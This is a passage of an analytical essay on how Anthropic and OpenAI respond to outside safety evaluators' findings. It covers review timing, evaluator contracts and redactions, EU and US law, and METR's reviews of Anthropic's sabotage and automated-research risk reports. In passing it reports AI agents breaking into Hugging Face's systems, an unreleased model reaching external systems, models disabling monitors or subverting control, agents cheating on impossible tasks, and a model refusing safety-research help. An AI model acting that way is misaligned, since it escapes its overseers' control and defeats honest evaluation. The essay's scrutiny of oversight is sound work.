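The policy's timing rules make it hard for a formal review to influence the decision it concerns. If Anthropic's executives approve a risk report, publish it and send it to the board on the same day, the reviewer may not receive it until day 7 and then has 30 days, so the comments could arrive on day 37. The next risk report is due between about day 90 and day 180, so the reviewer might wait two to five months for a response to an objection, even if Anthropic wanted to give one in that report. Anthropic says it will try to move toward finishing reviews before the board and the Trust consider the report, and that it may require this later.

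Comments that arrive before approval go to the chief executive and the RSO, but the policy doesn't require them to do anything with the comments. If a reviewer sent 12 objections and the executives approved the report the next day, the record would contain only the approval. It would look the same whether they had found nine objections wrong, planned repairs for two and judged the last too small to matter, or had approved the report without reading them all. If the executives had to record a decision and a reason for each objection, the reviewer could see which decisions to dispute.

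This is the practical difference between considering a finding and deciding what to do about it. Anthropic can do more than its policy requires. After reviewing the February report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version roughly as METR's revised review had anticipated. But if Anthropic ignored a reviewer's objections, the reviewer could not cite any rule against doing so.

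Anthropic's RSP commits the company to more follow-up on some kinds of finding than on others. Anthropic has promised either to monitor as described in its last risk report or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". If an evaluator discovers that it has stopped a type of monitoring described there, it would therefore have to resume the monitoring or, if the change was noteworthy, disclose it. If an evaluator finds a flaw in a model or safeguard, the test results may appear in the next risk report, which covers outside evaluations "as appropriate". If an evaluator finds a weakness in Anthropic's argument, the company doesn't have to mention it again. A risk report must look back at changes in safeguards, some earlier deployment decisions and missed goals, but not at objections to the previous report.

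Anthropic has something closer to a findings process for its own staff. When an employee reports a possible breach of the RSP, the company must investigate promptly, correct the problem if the report is substantiated, and document both the report and the results of the investigation. The board gets quarterly updates on these reports, including the unsubstantiated ones. The policy doesn't extend this process to outside reviewers.

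Anthropic also commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The RSP contains no procedure for answering reviewers, so Anthropic could pass this review without answering any of the 12 objections.

### OpenAI's advisory group

The trial version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* assigned an OpenAI team to help coordinate the company's third-party auditing. The April 2025 version gives oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of company leaders. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model with a "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with a "Critical" capability also needs adequate safeguards during development.

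OpenAI's advisory group reviews whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend releasing the model, testing it further or strengthening its protections, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. An outside finding can therefore affect a release only if people inside the company find it persuasive. For example, an evaluator might get past a safeguard in 5% of attempts. The advisory group could accept that result and still recommend release, because whether a 5% failure rate leaves the risk "sufficiently minimized" is a matter of judgment.

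OpenAI also chooses which outside groups to ask to test its models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it said it would work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" to test the model.

OpenAI took a more structured approach with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain the model to reach the "High" level in biology or hacking. Testing this took a lot of resources, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work themselves. Over several weeks, it collected "structured recommendations" from them, which are much easier to track than general comments because the company can accept or reject each one separately.

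In August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety framework after an unreleased model had reached external systems during internal hacking tests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### When the framework changes instead of the model

A developer can change the consequences of a finding by revising its framework. Anthropic revised the RSP four times in the five months after version 3.0 appeared in February 2026. A revision in May changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The earlier threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the people making them, The Next Web reported, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the change would better track the threat it was worried about.

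If an evaluator had reported in April that a model gave weapons makers significant help, the finding would have been evidence that the model had crossed the threshold. In June, under the new definition, the same finding would not have been enough. The new definition may well be better, but a log that recorded only "below threshold" would not show why the result changed. The entry should include the version of the framework that the evaluator used, and the developer should review the finding when it changes the definition.

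A developer can also resolve a finding about its own practice by revising a rule. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It responded by clarifying how to measure the interval and extending it to six months, arguing that this would avoid rushed and less thorough tests. That reason is plausible, and Anthropic deserves some credit for finding and reporting a small lapse itself. But it resolved the problem partly by relaxing the deadline it had missed. If an outsider had raised the finding, it would have been reasonable to ask for a separate check that the longer interval was safe.

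### Why developers keep the decision

Earlier versions of the RSP committed Anthropic to reducing its models' risks to acceptable levels regardless of what other developers did. Anthropic's main argument is that this commitment could backfire. If it paused to add safeguards while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It admits that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely enough to plan for.

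In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

The RSP also points out that outside review of risk reports has no established organizations or procedures, and calls the practice an experiment. This is a good reason not to give a reviewer a veto yet, because the reviewer could block a safe model by mistake and there is nobody to hear an appeal.

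But Anthropic doesn't object in principle to letting outsiders decide. It mainly objects to being bound by their decisions while its competitors are not. It recommends that third parties judge whether the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers are adequate, probably through regulation. In his November essay, Amodei proposed legislation covering testing, auditing and embedded evaluators.

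Critics reply that the result depends too much on trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz called the February version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change it at any time. He still expected it to have some influence on the company, and thought that among its most important parts were the points at which executives, the board or the Trust can block major advances. Channel NewsAsia reported that experts also worry about developers choosing their own evaluators. The Trust's power to approve reviewers partly addresses this at Anthropic, but apparently only for formal reviews.

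Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, criticized Anthropic for abandoning its promise to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions the company had made for safety or on principle, including delaying its Mythos model and using very strict biology filters. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that these decisions had cost Anthropic a lot, though he thought other considerations had left it little choice in several cases. The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up revenue when its own leaders see a danger, but much weaker evidence of what those leaders would do if only an outside evaluator saw one.

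The argument from competition also justifies less discretion than the RSP gives Anthropic. It could justify letting the company release a model over a reviewer's objection, but not leaving the objection unanswered, since writing down why it disagrees would hardly slow the company down. NASA's project managers also decide whether to fix a problem, and they still have to respond to the independent checkers who reported it. Some of Anthropic's reasons would be confidential, but its formal reviewers see the nearly unredacted report and could receive those reasons privately. Anthropic already expects to "invest some time in answering follow-up questions" from them, so it could write part of its response by recording those answers.

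## What laws, the White House accord and evaluators' contracts require after a finding

The main frontier AI laws in force in the European Union and California require developers to publish safety plans, describe the part that outside evaluators played, and report serious incidents. They don't require a developer to respond to each problem an outside evaluator reports. A finding has legal consequences mainly when it also reveals an incident, a false statement or a broken commitment.

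### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The rules have applied since August 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

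Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under that chapter, a developer normally has independent external evaluators test a new model. It can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

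The developer then sends the AI Office a Model Report that justifies the release. The report includes any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and explains whether and how their input informed the decision to go ahead. This explanation is the closest the code comes to requiring a reply to evaluators, but a developer could probably satisfy the requirement by addressing a dozen objections in one paragraph. The developer must also update the report if it has reason to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the release. A finding that METR would rate as critical could require an update, but one it would rate as significant probably wouldn't.

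The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can formally request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses. A finding by an expert working for the Commission can therefore lead to a compulsory fix, but a finding by an evaluator the developer hired can do so only if the AI Office reads the report and takes up the problem.

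### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before releasing a new frontier model, such a developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. It doesn't have to publish the evaluators' objections or its answers to them.

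Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes behavior in an evaluation designed to elicit it. A developer would therefore not have to report an incident if Apollo Research provoked a model into disabling its monitors during a test, but might have to if Apollo found the same behavior in records of the model's ordinary work inside the company.

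SB 53 could also make a promise to answer findings legally enforceable. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that doesn't follow the safety framework it published under the law. A developer that promised in that framework to answer every finding within 30 days would risk a penalty for missing the deadline. It could remove the promise from the framework, but it would have to publish the change and a justification within 30 days. Developers currently have little reason to make the promise, because it would expose them to a penalty they can otherwise avoid.

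New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident.

| Instrument | Applies from | What a finding can trigger | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | An account to the AI Office of how evaluators' input affected the decision; an updated report if the case for release no longer holds | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
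| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | An incident report, if the finding reveals a critical safety incident | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | An incident report within 72 hours, on the same condition | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Nothing specific | None |

### Audits, certificates and the accord

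Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. Because the audits are annual, the auditor in 2029 can check what happened to the problems found in 2028. But unless someone has a duty to act on the report, an auditor who finds the same problem can do little more than report it again. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to respond to their auditors' recommendations.

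Two California bills would have regulated external evaluators. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have received some protection from injury lawsuits. The certifier could withdraw a certificate, so a developer that ignored its findings could have lost that protection. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with the state and let the public report their misconduct. Its rules applied only to auditors, so developers could still have ignored their findings.

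The federal FRONTIER Act is only a proposal. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leading AI executives signed on September 29, 2026, is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding". Reuters described it as a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures but doesn't explain how the reviews should work. The accord has still had some effect. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented its new agreements with evaluators partly as support for its commitments under the accord.

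### How a contract can keep a finding secret

Evaluators' contracts limit whom they can tell about a finding, which can keep regulators from hearing about it and following up. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements with outside testers. One excerpt lets testers use their results in research publications only if OpenAI has reviewed the text and approved it in writing. OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that payment never depended on a test's results.

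The excerpts define confidential information broadly, including unreleased models and their outputs, the tester's own work product, and the terms of the agreement itself. A model counts as unreleased if the public can't use it when the tester wants to publish. A finding that led OpenAI to shelve a model would therefore stay confidential unless OpenAI agreed to its disclosure. In one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

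An exception covers disclosures required by law or a court order, though the tester must still try to limit what it reveals. SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state but doesn't require evaluators to do so, so an evaluator who reported one voluntarily might be breaking its contract. The law's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, not the staff of outside organizations. A court might refuse to enforce a contract in such a case, but a small nonprofit would probably not want to take that risk. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents that he said showed a "loss of control". A court in a case like this could also order evaluators or the company to produce documents that a contract keeps from the public.

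### The negotiations of October 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had been seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5. One of those people said Anthropic's position toward some evaluators seemed to have shifted by October 8.

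Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters cited anonymous sources, but it also saw a contract that could bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. This is consistent with the excerpts OpenAI had published a year earlier.

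Evaluators were also bargaining over terms. More than 200 researchers signed a public letter that set minimum conditions, including independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

Formal rights don't remove all the pressure on an evaluator. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had shaped their judgment calls in drafting and editing the report. Readers know this only because the evaluators disclosed it, and no contract clause would have revealed it.

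### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's employee-like access a week after the talks had reportedly shifted. Anthropic has three tiers of access with different publication rights, according to Channel NewsAsia. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact information, but the evaluators can publicly challenge the redactions. METR is in the third tier, with publication rights similar to the second tier's and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Even METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

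Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can demand narrow redactions, and METR may publicly question them as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. A first-tier evaluator such as SecureBio could need permission even to mention a serious problem it found, so whether a finding becomes public might depend on who made it.

The first published result of the arrangement, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its redaction right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. The company said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

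METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing their contents. This is much better than redacting evidence without saying so, because readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. They still can't check the reasoning behind those conclusions. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

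METR had worked under tighter terms at OpenAI that summer, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a full 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose redactions.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16, 2026. Transluce is a nonprofit research lab that studies AI behavior, and Goodfire is a company that analyzes what happens inside models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes shared protocols for matters such as disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but each assessor has its own scope and conditions.

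| Assessor | What it examines | What it can publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | A report under its own editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
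| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of these contracts. Transluce takes no payment, and its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, get six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

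If Transluce found that the internal-only model deceived its users, it couldn't publish the result but would give the complete findings to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also take disagreements over access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary. This arrangement is valuable because a secret finding reaches people other than the managers whose work it concerns. But Transluce's published terms don't require OpenAI or the committee to reply, fix anything or tell a regulator.

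### Apollo's redaction and attestation terms

Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for *subversion*, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Subversion is when a model undermines the methods that keep it or its successors aligned or under control. Apollo made "meta-transparency" a condition, meaning that it can publicly explain the limits of its work.

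Under the main publication terms, which Mowshowitz quoted, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. OpenAI can still ask Apollo to redact an embarrassing fact if it is confidential, as most embarrassing facts about a company's internal systems are.

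Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in what the agreement calls an *attestation*. For example, an engineer might mention over lunch that the system for monitoring internal agents was switched off for three days in August. That gap would matter because one of the four claims Apollo is assessing is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

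Apollo couldn't repeat what the engineer said, but it could look for the gap in the monitoring records and publish it if the records showed it clearly. Otherwise it would ask OpenAI to attest to the gap, and could report it if OpenAI agreed. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited the conclusion, perhaps by saying it couldn't establish that monitoring had been continuous.

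The rule is reasonable because an engineer can be wrong, and publishing a rumor could damage the company unfairly. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason not to refuse, because readers will wonder what it wouldn't confirm. But an attestation establishes only whether something is true. OpenAI could confirm that the monitoring had stopped without deciding what to do about it, whereas a disposition would have to include that decision.

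### The case for secrecy

Developers have two main reasons for controlling publication, the first of which is security. Anthropic argues that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors. A report on how agents avoided a monitor could teach someone to build agents that do the same.

The second is competition. Anthropic treats information about computing resources and training as commercially sensitive. The companies also fear that evaluators will pass secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the companies discussed having employees watch embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. Such a bar would make it harder for evaluators to see which practices are unusually weak, because comparing developers is one of the best ways to do so.

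Trade secrecy can serve safety as well as profit. If METR published the technique that had sped up Anthropic's research most, every other developer could copy it, and the field might move faster than its safeguards. This argument covers technical details, but it doesn't explain why an evaluator should need approval to reveal that a serious finding exists or that the developer has declined to fix the problem. Someone who knows about the problem could also give the unredacted finding to a regulator or a board committee, as Transluce will.

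### What the critics object to

OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers before the announcement, and all three then criticized it. One, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organizations that investigated the Hugging Face incident. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he argued that embedded auditing works only if auditors get an employee's access instead of being hired for a specific job. Another, Mikita Balesni, said that during the week he left, he saw auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, although Altman had already promised them employee-like access. Mowshowitz, who collected the researchers' statements, wrote that they thought the structure made it easy for OpenAI to hide things. He noted that OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing them, improperly sharing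 information in an outside safety collaboration, could make other employees afraid to talk to assessors.

The researchers have a dispute with their former employer, but people outside it raised similar objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to interview employees, who she said "help you find your blind spots". Apollo can have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI if anyone else approaches Apollo. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves the individual researchers.

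OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Early access may well expand, as it did at Anthropic. Still, as Mowshowitz observed, none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. If the company had stopped running a test it promised to run, an assessor would find out only by chance.

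The disagreement over access became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was interpreting the evaluation's scope as only one part of a model's training, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access. Chen said it included the company's largest reinforcement learning run, transcripts, monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could request more. Neither side publicly identified a request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

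Nightingale's researchers expect that Apollo will probably have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion. Apollo's terms would let it explain why, but OpenAI would then have to deal with a complaint from Apollo about access, and might have no finding about its models to address.

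## How METR and Anthropic handled disagreements over three risk reports

METR has published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which together are the fullest public record of what happens to an outside evaluator's findings. METR's *Featured Research* dates them to October 28, 2025, March 12, 2026, and May 8, 2026. In each review, METR listed its disagreements and rated each as minor, significant or critical, though it rated none critical. It also recorded which issues Anthropic's revisions to the text had resolved or would resolve.

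| Anthropic document | Issues before revision | Issues after revision | What METR based the later list on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot sabotage report | 6 significant, 17 minor | 3 significant, 9 minor | The last version Anthropic sent |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report | 8 significant, 15 minor | 6 significant, 9 minor | A revised version Anthropic sent |
| Automated-research section of the February 2026 Risk Report | 5 significant, 4 minor | 4 significant, 3 minor | Changes METR expected Anthropic to make |

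METR gave totals only for the pilot. The other figures are counts of the issues it listed.

### The pilot report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) practiced making a kind of safety argument that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models. They concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" sabotage risk, meaning the risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions.

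METR started on a draft in August 2025. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was very low but left three significant issues open. METR thought Anthropic was too confident both that its tests showed how the model really behaves and that the model's written reasoning would reveal bad motives. METR also thought Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage.

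The finding with the clearest effect came from a questionnaire in which METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not taught the model to make its written reasoning look better than it was. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its risk report and later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Haiku 4.5. According to Bowman and colleagues, the drafting and reviews also supported changes to training meant to make models' reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor.

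This example includes almost every stage of handling a finding, from an outsider's question to a corrected fact and a change in practice, but not verification that the finding was resolved. METR described Anthropic's suggested steps for future models as promising but did not report testing them. It had also planned to check the questionnaire by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. By the time it published, it had completed only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

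METR published only its final review of the pilot, so readers can't see most of the issues that Anthropic resolved. The number of issues fell from 23 to 12, and some of the 12 were new, so more than half of the original issues must have been removed.

Bowman and colleagues replied to the reviews in general terms. They largely agreed with METR and with Anthropic's internal reviewers, but didn't endorse every concern, and thought more time could have settled some disagreements. They chose to publish instead of waiting for consensus, which was reasonable for a pilot, and described some possible improvements in an appendix. But readers can't tell from the announcement which of METR's 12 remaining issues Anthropic accepted, which it planned to fix and which it thought were mistaken.

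### Reviewing the report before and after revision

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 reached the same conclusion about a more capable model. METR received it on February 11, 2026, and sent back a draft review on February 25. Anthropic sent a revised version on March 3, and METR published a review of each version. METR recommends using the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it.

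One significant issue in METR's review of the February version was that Anthropic had argued mainly about reinforcement learning, although other stages of training could also give a model bad goals. In its review of the revised version, METR listed this issue as removed. It also raised its rating of the reasoning behind the affected claim from "significant issue(s)" to "sufficient", and changed its view of the claim from "mostly agree" to "agree".

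Publishing both reviews was fairer than publishing either one alone. The first showed readers how many problems the original report contained, and the second gave Anthropic credit for its revisions. Without that credit, developers would have less reason to revise their reports.

However, the only disposition a pair of reviews can show is a fix. Six significant issues were still open after the revision, and the reviews don't give Anthropic's reasons for leaving them. Anthropic may have disagreed with METR, postponed the work until its next report, or run out of time, since it sent the revision only six days after receiving the draft review.

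The reason matters for at least one of the six, the missing claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Anthropic had included this claim in its 2025 pilot but left it out of the Opus 4.6 report. METR rated its absence as significant, and the issue was still open in March. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic predicted that some other frontier AI developers would be substantial users of the model, so it may have dropped the claim because it was no longer true. If so, Anthropic should have reassessed the risk the claim was meant to rule out, and a recorded disposition would have shown whether it did.

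The issues also have no identifying numbers, which makes them hard to follow from one report to the next. METR's October concern about how well the tests reflect real behavior reappeared as a significant issue in both 2026 sabotage reviews. Its concern about the difficulty of sabotage reappeared in February, in a slightly different form, and then disappeared after the March revision. Readers can discover this only by comparing long documents and deciding which issues are the same.

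METR made other criticisms that it did not count as issues. It thought some information from one redacted passage could be public, and that the label on another redaction was incomplete. It also recommended that Anthropic extend its automatic monitoring of Claude Code, its coding tool, from 10% of use to nearly all of it. Both reviews include this recommendation, and neither records a response. This gap is strange because the extra monitoring would probably reduce risk more than rewriting an unclear sentence, which METR did count as an issue.

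### Issues resolved by private correspondence

METR used the label "issue resolved by private correspondence" when it dropped an issue because of something Anthropic had told it but had not put in the risk report. The public therefore may not be able to see why METR dropped the issue. METR used the label three times in its review of the February version, and readers got very different amounts of information in each case.

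In the first case, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research much less often than earlier models. METR wanted to know why. Anthropic explained the cause privately and METR withdrew the issue, but readers still don't know the cause.

In the second, METR wanted to know whether AI agents wrote down their reasoning when they decided to cheat on impossible tasks. Anthropic said they generally did. METR published this answer, but readers can't check it.

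The third issue concerned a test on which Opus 4.6 did so badly that Anthropic didn't trust the result. METR thought Anthropic should still state the score, and Anthropic confirmed privately that it was low. Anthropic then added information to the March version of its report, so METR removed the issue altogether.

The third case is the best one for developers to follow, because the resolution stayed private only temporarily. Some information will have to stay private, but readers can at least see from the label that they are relying on METR's judgment. METR also sometimes relied on Anthropic's word. In the pilot, for example, METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models.

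METR also disclosed what worried it in the private evidence. The issue it lowered from significant to minor concerned whether Anthropic's training environments rewarded models for seeking power. Anthropic told METR that its automated scan of the environments had failed on 4% of them. Staff had then done a basic check that these looked no worse than the rest. METR found this mostly reassuring but kept a minor issue open.

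Private evidence can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one set of its experiments had methodological problems and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable at the task than the published results suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report contained mistakes.

### The survey of 16 employees

The third review covers the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about automated research. Anthropic was concerned that AI models could speed up technical progress dangerously, especially in AI itself. It rated the risk "very low" because it thought Opus 4.6 was far from able to take over researchers' work.

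Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests that the tests could no longer show its limits. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. Eleven people chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

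Anthropic contacted those five people and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or, on reflection, had become more pessimistic about the model. It wrote in its risk report, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR already knew of this survey because Anthropic had also used it in the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. In its March review, METR raised a minor issue with the phrase "0 of 16 participants", which it thought somewhat overstated the results. METR then believed that all five people had changed their answers to negative ones.

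This was wrong. In correspondence about the later review, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different", and it may have been right, but it had counted a missing answer as a no. METR said an accurate summary would be that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer directly.

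METR rated this as a significant issue. The error affected only one of 16 answers, but the survey was Anthropic's main evidence, and this person's original answer had pointed the other way. An outsider could not have found the error by reading the risk report. METR learned of it because it could ask Anthropic about the follow-up.

The review took nine weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
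| March 6 | Anthropic gave a small METR team a private document with more of its evidence |
| March 25 | METR sent Anthropic a draft list of its disagreements |
| April 14 | METR sent a draft of its review |
| April 27 | METR sent two reviews, one of the existing report and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain changes |
| May 8 | METR published both |

METR was sensible to send the list of disagreements first, because Anthropic could correct misunderstandings before METR based a review on them. But nine weeks is a long time in AI development, and METR had to point out that neither the report nor the review applied to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model.

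### Two issues removed and seven left open

METR removed two issues from its second review. One was the missing answer, and the other was a minor issue about the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the software around the model, but Anthropic left the word out of its risk report. This made the result sound stronger, because a model that can't replace a researcher after modest improvements might still do so after large ones.

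Anthropic could fix both problems by editing a sentence. Most of the seven issues that remained would take more work:

| Open issue | Severity | What METR suggested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The lowest possible answer was "under 50%" | Significant | Add an option such as "under 1%", or let people enter any percentage |
| People may be poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | Use other evidence too, such as the efficiency of algorithms over time |
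| Anthropic didn't show that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields | Significant | Make the argument explicitly, with evidence from several fields |
| AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it | Significant | Watch for earlier signs of progress |
| Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk | Minor | Nothing specific |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | Use neutral wording |
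| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Survey more people |

To see the first issue, suppose all 16 employees thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher within three months. All would have chosen the lowest answer, and Anthropic could still have written that none believed the model met the threshold. But a 40% chance is much too high to conclude that the risk is very low.

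A less obvious problem is that Anthropic followed up only with people who gave high estimates. This could catch misreadings that made estimates too high but not those that made them too low, so it could only lower the result, even if everyone involved was honest. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

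### Whether Anthropic made the changes

In March, METR had at least read a revised report before it removed any issues. In May, it removed two issues without seeing the revised text, because it expected Anthropic to make the changes.

METR was open about this. It recommended its original review to readers and promised a further review if changes in the updated public report materially affected its opinions. But the promise doesn't clearly cover the case where Anthropic made no changes.

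It is unclear whether Anthropic made the revision. When METR announced the reviews, it said only that the revision was expected. It is also unclear whether Anthropic changed its later surveys, for instance by adding an answer lower than "under 50%". Either organization could have settled both questions by adding a dated note beside each issue.

One of the open issues became more pressing. METR had objected that Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research without fully automating it. By August, Anthropic was reporting signs that its models' ability to do automated research was accelerating, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic may have been responding to METR, or may have noticed the acceleration itself. In the autumn, METR studied the pace of Anthropic's research directly.

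### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

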